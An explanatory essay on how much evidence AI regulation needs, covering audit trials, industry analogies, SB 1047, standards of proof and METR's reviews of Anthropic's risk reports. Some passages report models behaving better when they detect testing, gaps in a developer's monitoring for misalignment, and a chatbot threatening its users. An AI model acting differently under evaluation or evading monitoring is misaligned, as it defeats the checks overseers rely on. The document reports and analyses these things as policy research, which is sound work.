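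Near the end of the trial, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old rules to measure how much ordinary auditors had misreported. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and other airborne particles, but these backchecks found that 59 percent did. Suspiciously, 73 percent of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the backcheck readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant.

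The reform cut such false reports by about 80 percent but did not eliminate misreporting. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary.) Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the plants that cleaned up were mainly the worst polluters and many of them stayed above the limits.

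The regulator's behaviour probably explains this pattern, since the dirtiest plants had the most to lose from an honest audit. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity over 70 percent of the time. It did so less than 10 percent of the time for plants less than 50 percent over the limit.

The finding on honesty is stronger than the one on pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference in pollution, and capping the highest 1 percent of readings reduces the effect to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real, but the result still depends heavily on a few plants. They also tested the four changes only as a package, so we can't tell from the trial which of them a government could leave out.

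### Whether AI evaluation has the same support factors

Gujarat had legal limits for each pollutant and standard ways to measure it, so if two competent engineers disagreed widely about the same chimney, one of them had probably made a mistake or lied. AI evaluation mostly lacks such limits and standard measurements. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes techniques for evaluating AI models as "nascent and ad hoc". Two honest auditors could reach different conclusions about whether a model would help somebody make a weapon, and a regulator couldn't easily tell whether auditors disagreed honestly or one was favouring a client.

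Backchecks would be easier for AI in one way, because a second team could run the same tests on an exact copy of the model if the developer gave it access. But Bommasani and colleagues report evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested. If a model behaves better under test, the auditor and the backchecker may both get the same wrong answer. Their agreement would show that the auditor was honest, but not that the model was safe. An unannounced visit could catch a Gujarat plant that cleaned up only for audits it expected, but surprise wouldn't help against a model that recognises the test itself.

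**A regulator able to punish.** In the year before the trial, the Gujarat regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10 percent of the plants. Few AI regulators have comparable powers over developers, and New York's enforcement of its hiring-software law shows that regulators don't always use the powers they have. Under the American accord of September 2026, companies have promised to hire their own auditors, which leaves in place the conflict of interest that the Gujarat reform removed.

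Assigning auditors by lot requires enough auditors who can take over quickly. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the trial, and each visit took about a day. Reviewers of a draft of the California report called the market for outside AI evaluation immature. An AI auditor may also need months to learn a developer's systems, so drawing lots every year could produce independent auditors who don't understand the systems they audit. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client takes a lot of work.

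A plant owner in Gujarat who feared an honest audit could buy or run pollution-control equipment that already existed. An AI developer can add a filter or delay a release, but there may be no reliable way to remove a dangerous ability from the model. If there isn't, honest audits would lead to fewer fixes than they did in Gujarat, unless the regulator could stop the release.

AI evaluation therefore has at most part of what made the whole reform work. The closest match is the first half of the mechanism, in which auditors report more honestly once their clients no longer choose and pay them. That half depends more on auditors' incentives than on the details of factory pollution. Duflo and colleagues believe auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth wherever clients choose and pay them, and they cite a study of credit ratings that points the same way. The study compared ratings of the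 same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies had more business at stake. Because the same bias appears in Indian factory audits and American credit ratings, it is less likely to be peculiar to one place or industry.

### Strong distant evidence and weak direct evidence

The direct evidence on AI audits so far comes mostly from New York, and it is much weaker than a randomised trial. Interviews with auditors there suggest that a client could get a flattering audit, but they can't show how often auditors skew their results, or what would happen if someone other than the client chose the auditor.

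The Gujarat trial shows how auditors in one industry responded to a change in incentives. The interviews help show whether AI auditors face similar pressure, and so whether the trial is relevant to them.

A rough calculation shows why both matter. Suppose a regulator initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that assigning AI auditors by lottery and paying them centrally would make their reports more accurate. She also thinks there is a 40 percent chance that AI auditing resembles Gujarat in the ways that matter. If it does, the trial raises the chance of success to 90 percent. If it doesn't, the trial tells her nothing and the chance stays at 30 percent. Overall, she should put the chance at

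$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.54$$

A perfect trial in Gujarat, one that made success certain wherever the resemblance held, would raise the overall chance of success only to 0.58. If interviews with AI auditors instead raised the chance of a resemblance from 0.4 to 0.6, the overall chance of success would be 0.66. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why, once there is a good study of a distant industry, a modest study of the AI industry is often worth more than another excellent study of the distant one.

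Harvard Business School's *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a summary for managers, already applies the Gujarat result to supply chains. It suggests that better incentives for auditors could lead a company's suppliers to improve their conditions. That is reasonable if the company will drop bad suppliers, since the threat of losing its business would replace the regulator's penalties. The Gujarat reform made false reports about 80 percent less likely, which means they were roughly five times as common under the old rules, when the factory chose and paid the auditor. The summary wrongly states that they were 80 percent more likely under those rules, so anyone borrowing a result should check the original study.

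### Tobacco, energy and the internet in California's report

Most borrowed evidence in AI policy comes from history rather than trials. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three academic and policy leaders for advice on governing AI, and their team published the California report the following June. It does not support or oppose any particular bill. It relies heavily on three historical cases:

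- The internet's designers built it for a small, trusted community and gave little attention to security. In 1988 a student's program spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of connected machines within a day, but many of the underlying weaknesses remained. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that early design choices are hard to reverse.
- Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while in public they stressed uncertainty. The lesson drawn is that governments should require companies to be open about risks.
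- Oil companies privately forecast global warming quite accurately from the late 1960s onwards and played it down in public. Bommasani and colleagues take this as an argument for outside checks on what companies claim.

Bommasani and colleagues say that comparisons with other industries can identify patterns that help predict what may happen in a new field, but that no two situations are entirely parallel. They note that developers can test AI in isolation and have more control over its release than the internet's designers had. They don't claim that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies.

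The tobacco and oil cases show that a company that knows about a serious risk may hide it if the truth would cost it money. One clear case is enough to show that this can happen. The same could plausibly happen in AI, since developers know more about their models than anyone else and would lose sales if people thought the models were dangerous. But the cases can't show how often companies behave this way, because both are famous for the deception.

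The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because, as critics noted when the draft came out, AI companies have published safety frameworks and test results, some of them alarming. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Such disclosures make outright concealment on the scale of the tobacco industry's less likely. But voluntary openness may stop when it becomes expensive, and it is already patchy. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index in which major developers scored an average of 31 percent for transparency about how they reduce risks.

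The cases are weakest as evidence about remedies. Bommasani and colleagues argue that outside assessment of the oil companies' research could have led to better climate policy. That may be true, but nobody tried it, and governments did little even though independent scientists had reached similar conclusions about warming. The tobacco case has the same problem, because outside researchers had published strong evidence of harm in the 1950s. Openness may be necessary but not enough, as Bommasani and colleagues accept.

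The report does include three shorter cases in which regulation existed and, in its view, worked: pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts. It cites a government estimate that seat belts save more than 8,900 American lives a year. These three cases are better evidence that safety rules can coexist with a thriving industry. But all three are successes, and some critics of the draft objected that its cases left out policy failures. The three cases therefore don't show how often rules that looked equally sensible turned out to be useless or harmful.

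### The nuclear comparison

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists 55 analogies for AI, including a tool, a brain, an alien, electricity and nuclear weapons. Each draws attention to different policies. Comparing AI to a product makes ordinary product safety rules seem natural, while comparing it to nuclear weapons makes people think about races between states and how to stop the technology from spreading. Maas suggests asking what each analogy leaves out, and doesn't try to find the correct one.

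The nuclear comparison has been influential. In May 2023, the leaders of OpenAI proposed that the most advanced AI projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. A critic quoted in the blog Making Science Public (2024) argues that regulation inspired by nuclear weapons wouldn't stop people from building powerful AI, but would protect technology companies from competition.

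The two sides disagree partly about support factors. Nuclear inspectors can track enriched uranium and plutonium because these are scarce, hard to make and impossible to copy. The advanced chips used to train large models are also scarce physical objects, so inspectors might be able to monitor training. But a finished model is a file, and once somebody has released or stolen it, inspectors can't count the copies. The comparison therefore supports inspecting large computing centres better than it supports controlling models already in circulation. If developers learn to build dangerous models with far fewer chips, its support for inspecting computing centres also becomes doubtful.

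The critic's point about competition is separate. The IAEA's main purpose is to stop new countries from getting nuclear weapons, so its designers wanted a system that keeps newcomers out. But in a commercial market, keeping newcomers out can raise prices and leave a few companies with too much power.

Bommasani and colleagues use the nuclear comparison differently, to defend acting before harm occurs. They write that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. That is true, but the prediction rests on well-tested physics, and no theory of similar quality predicts how an AI system would cause a catastrophe. The example shows that people can predict harm without having experienced it, but not whether they can do so reliably for AI.

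### Analogies picked to suit a conclusion

With 55 comparisons available, people can usually find one that supports what they already wanted. American officials could also choose among several comparisons in 1965, when they debated whether to send large forces to Vietnam. Supporters cited Munich, where Britain and France had given in to Hitler, and Korea, where American troops had held off an invasion. George Ball, the leading opponent inside the government, cited the French defeat in Vietnam.

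Suppose 12 industries have tried compulsory outside audits, and audits reduced harm in six of them. A supporter describes three of the successes and an opponent describes three of the failures. Both accounts are true, but a legislator learns almost nothing from either, because each side could have found three examples even if the overall record had been quite different. If someone had picked three industries at random, the chance that all three were successes would have been only 1 in 11, so three successes would have been real evidence that audits usually work.

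Advisers can get some of this benefit by naming the comparison set before they look at the results. For audits, the set might be every industry where the law requires an outside audit and somebody has measured the results. People will argue about the boundaries, and the industries will still differ from AI, but nobody can leave out credit-rating agencies just because they performed badly before the 2008 financial crisis.

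Evidence borrowed from an industry should also include the failures within it. A supporter of an IAEA for AI should explain what happened in Iraq, which ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while the agency was inspecting its declared sites. The agency later gained stronger powers to look for undeclared activity. That history suggests that an AI inspectorate would need ways to find hidden computing centres, which is more useful to a legislator than a general verdict on whether inspections work.

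Most differences between industries only weaken an analogy, but advisers should also look for the few that could turn good advice into bad advice. Maas gives an example from computer security, where publishing a software flaw has traditionally helped defenders more than attackers because the maker can fix it. Publishing dangerous AI findings could have the opposite effect, although some people infer from computer security that AI researchers should do it. If a model is good at manipulating people, no one can patch human gullibility, and publication may mainly help those who want to exploit it.

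The aviation argument has the same weak point. When an airline reports a faulty part, every other airline can check its own aircraft, and very few people could use the information to cause a crash. An AI incident report might describe a way around a model's safeguards that also works on other companies' models. If a regulator published such reports in full, the duty to report could increase harm. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that reports could go to the government in confidence and agencies could share anonymised findings with other developers.

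## How much proof a rule should need

Even after studying the trials, case studies and comparisons with other industries, a legislature will usually be unsure whether an AI rule would work. It then has to decide whether the evidence meets the *standard of proof*, which is how strong evidence must be to justify a given action. The argument over what that standard should be for AI became heated in 2024, when California nearly enacted a law meant to prevent AI catastrophes.

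### The argument over SB 1047

The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest AI models to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model under their control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Developers would also have needed a way to switch these models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

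The legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted that California might need to act alone, but wrote that its approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He also wrote that the state shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Both statements can hold if some evidence short of a catastrophe would be enough, but Newsom didn't specify what evidence. He objected more concretely that the bill covered only large, expensive models, which could give people a false sense of security because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. This objection concerns whether the bill would work, and it would apply however large the danger was.

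Scott Wiener, the senator who introduced the bill, rejected any suggestion that it was not based on empirical evidence. In a statement published by the California State Senate, he added that the veto left developers with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

Five days before the veto, 17 researchers published a short article on the same question, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote that the evidence of the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". One of the 17 was the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. When he announced the veto, Newsom said he was working with her and others on a science-based analysis of advanced models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). That work led to the California report of 2025.

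Bommasani and colleagues didn't define "highly committal" in their 2024 article. They also asked for strong evidence of the risk, but set no such standard for evidence that the policy would reduce it. They did support some regulation. They thought transparency requirements would help researchers analyse risks, and they wanted a system for reporting harm after a model's release.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, criticise numerical estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. A forecaster can get a probability from similar past cases, as motor insurers do, or from a reliable theory, which is part of how scientists estimate the risk from asteroids. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI extinction has neither, so the estimates are guesses. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction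 from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median forecasting expert put it at 0.38 percent.

Track records can't show whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first would score better. They don't object to such forecasts as research, but they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification, which a guess doesn't provide.

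In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's *marginal risks*. These are the risks that AI adds to what existing technology already makes possible, and Casado thought they were still largely hypothetical. He noted that people had called OpenAI's early model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since been in use for years with minimal effect on security threats. His firm has kept to this position and wants any new AI laws to define marginal risks clearly.

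Policymakers are right to ask about marginal risk, which compares the world with AI to the world without it, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend studying it. But requiring governments to understand marginal risk before they act sets no deadline, and developers hold much of the relevant information. For example, in October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had seen concerning results in trials of how much its models help with biological weapons, and that it had blocked possible attempts at misuse (reprinted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

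Casado has been open about his own interest. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that a venture capitalist is clearly biased and shouldn't drive the conversation, but that he "was actually driving the conversation" over SB 1047.

In 2024, the news site Transformer made the basic objection to demanding strong evidence before making rules. The best evidence that AI can cause a catastrophe would be a catastrophe, which the rules are meant to prevent.

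### A reply in four steps

A fuller reply came in 2025. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, separate two kinds of rule. *Substantive regulation* limits what developers may build, release or do. *Process regulation* covers how they work and what they must document or report. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a duty to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

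1. The supply of evidence about AI is skewed, so a lack of evidence for a risk is a poor reason to think that the risk is small.
2. Governments that demand a lot of evidence before acting will therefore neglect some real risks.
3. Process regulation is cheap and produces evidence.
4. Ignorance about AI risks is therefore a reason to adopt process regulation, even where it is a reason to postpone substantive regulation.

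Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate argument for delaying a ban. They list 15 process measures that a government could adopt now, such as model registration and protection for whistleblowers.

### How skewed the evidence is

Some of the skew comes from companies choosing what to disclose. Bing Chat, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2023, sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on its cause. Companies also have a legal reason to avoid creating evidence. Casper and colleagues quote advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could later help someone sue.

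Some harms are harder to study than others. Researchers can easily test whether a model makes openly racist statements, but subtle bias in how it describes people is harder to find, and most effects on society don't show up in a laboratory.

Another worry is that industry money distorts research. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of a handful of prestigious universities in which 88 percent of AI faculty had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken their money. The figure shows how common these ties are but not how much they distort research, because it counts a professor who had one small grant ten years ago the same as one who works for Google today.

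Evidence can also be skewed against the companies. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts of extinction are too high, because people who think AI is enormously powerful are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about it are more likely to take up forecasting. So company disclosures may understate the risk, and expert surveys may overstate it. Casper and colleagues discuss only the first problem at length.

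They also compare today's calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which spent decades manufacturing doubt. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and his statement sounds like some recent ones about AI. But by 1965 there was already strong evidence that smoking caused cancer. The doctor was wrong to dismiss that evidence, not to ask for evidence at all. Evidence on AI catastrophes, by contrast, is thin. The comparison is a good reason to check who is asking for more research and whether they are helping to produce it, but it can't show that they are mistaken.

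Casper and colleagues found that the 2024 article didn't disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and Li had co-founded an AI company. Readers should have known about these ties, but they don't make the argument for a high evidentiary standard any better or worse.

### What can be learned from silence

As with the missing audit reports in New York, silence about a harm is reassuring only if somebody would probably have reported it. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model is already causing some kind of harm, and that nobody reports harm that isn't happening. If $d$ is the chance that real harm would be reported, then by Bayes' rule the probability of harm after hearing nothing is

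$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no report}) = \frac{0.2(1-d)}{0.2(1-d) + 0.8}$$

| Chance that real harm would be reported | Probability of harm if there are no reports |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.11 |
| 90% | 0.02 |

A lack of reports nearly rules out a harm when reporting is good, but barely changes its probability when reporting is poor. The first premise is therefore right only about harms that few people are watching for.

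Casado's own examples differ in how likely anyone would be to notice the harm. He wrote that there hadn't been a single meaningful example of deepfakes skewing the 2024 US presidential election. Journalists, researchers and rival campaigns were looking for them, and a deepfake has to be seen by many people to have much effect, so the lack of examples is fairly good evidence that deepfakes didn't skew the election. If a chatbot had helped someone towards a biological weapon, probably only that person and perhaps the developer would know.

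The absence of accidents is also weaker evidence about the future than about the past. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. Even if each flight had a 10 percent chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would happen about 39 percent of the time ($0.9^9 \approx 0.39$). The next AI model is also more capable than the last, so it is more like the first flight of a new shuttle than the tenth flight of an old one.

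### What reviewers of Anthropic could see

A company can also publish a true statement that leaves readers with the wrong impression. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which came out in August, omitted material that the evaluation nonprofit METR could read. METR reviewed two parts of it.

The first covered misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, though mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. But examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought. Anthropic had the right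 to veto or redact the review but did neither.

The second part was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which the public report put at "not yet" a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, but a reader might have taken it to mean a factor as low as 1.2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

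In both cases the hidden evidence made METR more worried, which supports the first premise, but it didn't overturn the overall verdict that the risk was low either time. Both reviews concern the same report from one company, so they can't show how often this happens elsewhere.

The public still can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, so evidence can be skewed without anyone acting in bad faith. But outsiders are left with an expert opinion whose basis they can't examine, and under GRADE's rules, panels shouldn't rate that kind of opinion.

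### Two ways of being wrong

The second premise, that a high bar neglects some real risks, is true of any bar above zero. Suppose there are 100 suspected risks, of which 20 are real. Under a strict standard, the government regulates five of the real risks and one imaginary one. Under a looser standard, it regulates 15 real risks and 30 imaginary ones. If a neglected risk does ten times as much damage as a needless rule, the looser standard is better (80 units of damage against 151, counting each needless rule as one unit). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the strict standard is better (16 against 35). Casper and colleagues describe the mistake of neglecting real risks in detail but say much less about needless rules.

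Philosophers call the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one *inductive risk*. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements, because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis and they have to decide how much is enough. That depends on how bad a mistake would be. To use his example, people reasonably want much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

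Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let politicians decide what to do with it. But Rudner had already pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability has to accept that it is the right one.

Heather Douglas took the argument further in 2000, with the example of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which showed cancer. Counting the borderline slides as cancer makes overstating the danger more likely, and leaving them out makes understating it more likely, so the consequences of error matter well before anyone calculates a probability. METR had a similar problem, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Douglas thinks values can affect how much evidence is enough but are never evidence, so scientists still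 may not believe whatever suits their politics.

### A threshold for acting

The costs of error can be turned into a simple test. Let $r$ be the chance that a risk is real, $e$ the chance that a measure works if it is, $B$ the loss that the measure averts when it works, and $C$ its cost. Without the measure, the expected loss is $r \times B$. With it, society pays $C$ and still suffers the loss if the risk is real and the measure fails, so the total is $C + r(1-e)B$. The measure is worth adopting if the second total is smaller, which simplifies to

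$$r \times e \times B > C$$

No single standard of proof is right for all AI rules, because a rule that costs more needs stronger evidence. Suppose $r$ is 0.1, $e$ is 0.3 and $B$ is 1,000. The expected benefit is 30, so a measure that costs 10 passes and one that costs 100 fails on the same evidence. With $e$ and $B$ unchanged, $r$ has to exceed about 0.03 ($10/(0.3 \times 1000)$) for the first measure to pass and about 0.33 for the second.

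Doubt about whether a measure works matters as much as doubt about the danger. If $e$ falls from 0.3 to 0.05, the expected benefit falls to 5 and a measure costing 10 no longer justifies its cost, even though the estimate of the danger hasn't changed. A legislature that followed the 2024 article and looked only for strong evidence of the risk would miss this.

The formula also shows when the disagreements Narayanan and Kapoor describe matter. If $r$ is the median estimate from the 2022 tournament and the other numbers stay the same, the expected benefit is about 1.1 using the forecasters' estimate and 9 using the AI experts'. A rule costing 1 would pass on both estimates and a rule costing 100 would fail on both, so a government could decide on either rule without settling who is right. It would have to choose between the estimates only for a rule costing between about 1.1 and 9.

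A government that weighs costs against benefits and rejects the rule costing 10 is acting as if $r \times e$ were below 0.01, even if it refuses to put a number on $r$. It may be right, but it has no better grounds for that figure than its opponents have for theirs.

Still, Narayanan and Kapoor have two good objections to relying on the formula. The first is that people can justify almost anything by imagining a large enough disaster. If $B$ is a million, the expected benefit is 30 when $r$ is 0.0001 and 0.3 when $r$ is 0.000001, and nobody can tell those two risks apart. The second is about fairness. The formula adds up everybody's costs and benefits, so it leaves out who bears the costs. Restrictions on openly released models, for example, would fall mainly on the people and companies that use them.

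The formula also assumes that the choice is now or never and that $C$ includes any harm the measure does, such as false reassurance.

### Whether paperwork is cheap

The third premise is the weakest part of the reply by Casper and colleagues. They consider a rule requiring developers to register any model whose training exceeds a set cost or amount of computing power. The threshold might catch some companies by accident, but they call the risk of extra paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the many dangers AI poses to society.

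Whether registration passes the test depends on how much of the danger it would remove, as well as on its cost. If $r$ is 0.1 and $B$ is 1,000, but registration by itself prevents only one disaster in a thousand ($e$ = 0.001), the expected benefit is 0.1. A registration duty that cost 1 would therefore fail, despite being a hundred times cheaper than the measure that failed earlier. The better argument for registration is that it would help the government make later decisions, a benefit not included in $e$.

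Registration is probably cheap, but some other process measures are expensive, such as an outside risk assessment of every advanced model. A $1 million assessment would hardly matter to a company spending $1 billion on a model, but it might make one spending $5 million give up. The cost and computing thresholds that Casper and colleagues defend protect smaller companies from this expense. Publishing too much about security measures could also help thieves, so Casper and colleagues ask only for a general description.

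Casper and colleagues answer that a legal duty to carry out risk assessments would be little extra trouble for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which had already promised to do them. But if these companies would have kept their promises anyway, the law would also achieve little. It would matter mainly for companies that would otherwise break their promises or had never made any.

Process regulation doesn't always produce evidence either. New York's hiring-software law, for example, requires audits, but researchers could find few of them. A duty to report known dangers could also discourage a company from looking for them. Casper and colleagues partly address this by proposing that courts compare a company's documents with those of its competitors, so that a company that hadn't looked would stand out.

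The line between the two kinds of rule is also less clear than the food example suggests. A duty to test a model before release is process regulation if the developer can release the model whatever the result, but it is part of a substantive rule if a regulator can block a model that fails. SB 1047 combined process rules on safety plans with substantive rules on liability and a compulsory off switch. This may be why supporters could see it as modest while opponents saw it as highly committal.

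Some companies fear that reporting duties will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the reported information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. That is mostly right, although lawmakers can misread the information, for example by assuming that incidents have become more common when they are only being counted better.

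Not knowing what works is therefore a reason to favour process regulation when the duties it imposes are fairly cheap, hard to evade and likely to change a later decision, but not a reason to favour paperwork in general.

### Standards of proof in law

Courts have long required more proof for some actions than for others. American law uses these standards, among others. Judges mostly avoid giving percentages, so the figures are rough.

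| Standard | Example of use | Approximate confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | Searching a house | Can be below 50% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil lawsuits | Just over 50% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Committing someone to a psychiatric hospital | About 75% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal conviction | Above 90% |

The differences follow from inductive risk. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. In a dispute over money, a mistake in either direction is about equally bad, so a probability just over 50 percent is enough.

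Regulators usually work under other tests. In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down a stricter workplace limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, because the agency responsible hadn't shown that workers faced a significant risk under the existing limit. But the lead opinion added that the agency didn't need anything close to scientific certainty. For new medicines, the burden of proof is on the manufacturer, which has to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. If nobody has good evidence either way, the workplace rule fails and the drug stays off the market.

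An AI bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). One critic, Nathan Calvin, thought this seemed to set an enormously high bar. Mowshowitz considered the bill stronger in some ways than the rival FRONTIER Act and weaker in others. He wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

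One reason to involve a judge is that a government that could block models on its own authority might use the power against a company it disliked. But that doesn't explain why the danger must be imminent. Suppose a one-month block costs 10 and has a 90 percent chance of averting a loss of 1,000 if the danger is real. The block is worthwhile if $r$, the probability that the danger is real, is above about 0.01. An equally effective permanent ban that costs 500 needs an $r$ above about 0.56. A court could protect companies by demanding strong proof for a ban and much less for a short pause, just as police need less evidence to search a house than a jury needs to convict its owner.

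Imminence is also an awkward test for AI. If a developer is about to publish a model that anyone can download, the harm may be a year away, but the last chance to prevent it is before publication. The developer would hold most of the evidence the government needs to prove its case. METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to see such evidence and could publish only part of it. A high standard of proof is much harder for a government to meet if it has no right to inspect.

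### What the two sides still disagree about

In July 2025, the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article and three others published a longer version of their case in the journal *Science*. Their position was now considerably closer to that of their critics. They no longer asked for a high standard of evidence before highly committal policy, and wrote that policymakers should not stay idle while evidence is weak. They acknowledged that the tobacco industry had exploited uncertainty to prevent regulation. They also recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. The *Science* article listed its authors' ties to industry.

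Both sides now want governments to use regulation to produce evidence. The *Science* article also calls for governments to help experts reach agreement. An interview about the article, published by the research institute Stanford HAI, describes scientific consensus as potentially powerful for AI policy, even when the consensus is about what remains uncertain.

The two papers still differ on how much governments should require. The *Science* paper recommends that governments "incentivize" testing before release, whereas Casper and colleagues would let them require outside risk assessments. The *Science* paper also warns against relying entirely on computing power or cost to decide which models a rule covers. Casper and colleagues agree that these are poor measures of danger, but think they may be the only practical ones until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

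The two papers also differ on marginal risk. The *Science* paper calls for research to concentrate on it, while Casper and colleagues warn that estimates of future marginal risk will always be partly speculative. If they are right, a government that waits for a good estimate before adopting a substantive rule could wait indefinitely.

Neither side has proposed a number for how likely a catastrophe must be before a government may restrict a model. Casper and colleagues say only that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone such restrictions, but not necessarily a decisive one. Supporters of the precautionary principle go further and hold that scientific uncertainty alone shouldn't delay action against a serious threat.

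## What the precautionary principle requires

The *precautionary principle* is the idea that governments should guard against a serious threat before scientists have proved it is real. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, traces it to German environmental policy in the 1970s and mentions at least fourteen international documents that contain some version of it. These versions differ so much that a government might have to ban a product under one and do nothing under another.

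### Weak and strong versions

Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, divides any version of the principle into three adjustable parts. The *harm condition* is how bad the threatened outcome must be, the *knowledge condition* is how much evidence of the threat there must be, and the *remedy* is what the government should then do. For example, a government might decide that if a model could help someone kill thousands of people, and credible scientists find this plausible, the developer must report dangerous incidents. The principle would be stronger if the government also acted on smaller harms or weaker evidence, or if it banned the model instead of requiring reports.

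The table compares four versions of the principle. Governments adopted the first at a UN conference in Rio de Janeiro. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote the second at a meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. The third comes from the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). The fourth is the strictest on a list that Sunstein quotes.

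| Version | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Scientists are not fully certain | Governments may not use this uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread statement (1998) | Any harm to health or the environment | Scientists have not fully established some causes and effects | Take precautions, and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry on the activity |
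| European Commission (2000) | Danger beyond the level that society has chosen to accept | A scientific evaluation finds grounds for concern but can't determine the risk | Anything from research to a ban, in proportion to the chosen level of protection |
| Prohibitory version | Substantial harm | The activity might cause it | Ban the activity unless its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk |

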